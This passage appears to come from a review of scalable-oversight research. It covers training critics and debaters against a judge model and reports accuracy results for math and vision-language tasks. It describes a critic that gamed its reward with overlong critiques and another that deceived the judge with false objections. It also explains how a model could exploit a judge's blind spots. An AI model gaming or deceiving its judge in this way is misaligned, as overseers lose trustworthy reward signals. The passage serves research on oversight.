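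Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. Before the judge votes, the critic argues that the solution is wrong. If the solution earns a reward of r, the critic earns 1 − r. The same model learns both roles. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer than without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference.

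Without a length limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with a limit of up to 150 words. They also describe a similar experiment by another group, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to deceive the judge with false objections.

Adhikari and Lapata trained vision-language models to imitate their judge's written reasoning, without rewarding the models for persuading the judge. LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.1% when it trained on reasoning from debates, but fell to 43.4% when it trained on reasoning from consultancy. A judge that hears only one side can therefore pass on its mistakes even without reinforcement learning.

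A critic should be less effective when the judge can't see the image. In mathematics, the judge can read the solution and check whether the critic's objection holds. If a critic of the street answer objects that the third pedestrian is walking away, a text-only judge has to ask the perception model, and if that model makes the same mistake as the answer, the judge will wrongly reject the objection. A developer training a model against such a judge would need people to regularly check a sample of rewarded answers against the images, since the reward can rise either because the answers are improving or because the model has learned which errors the perception model misses.
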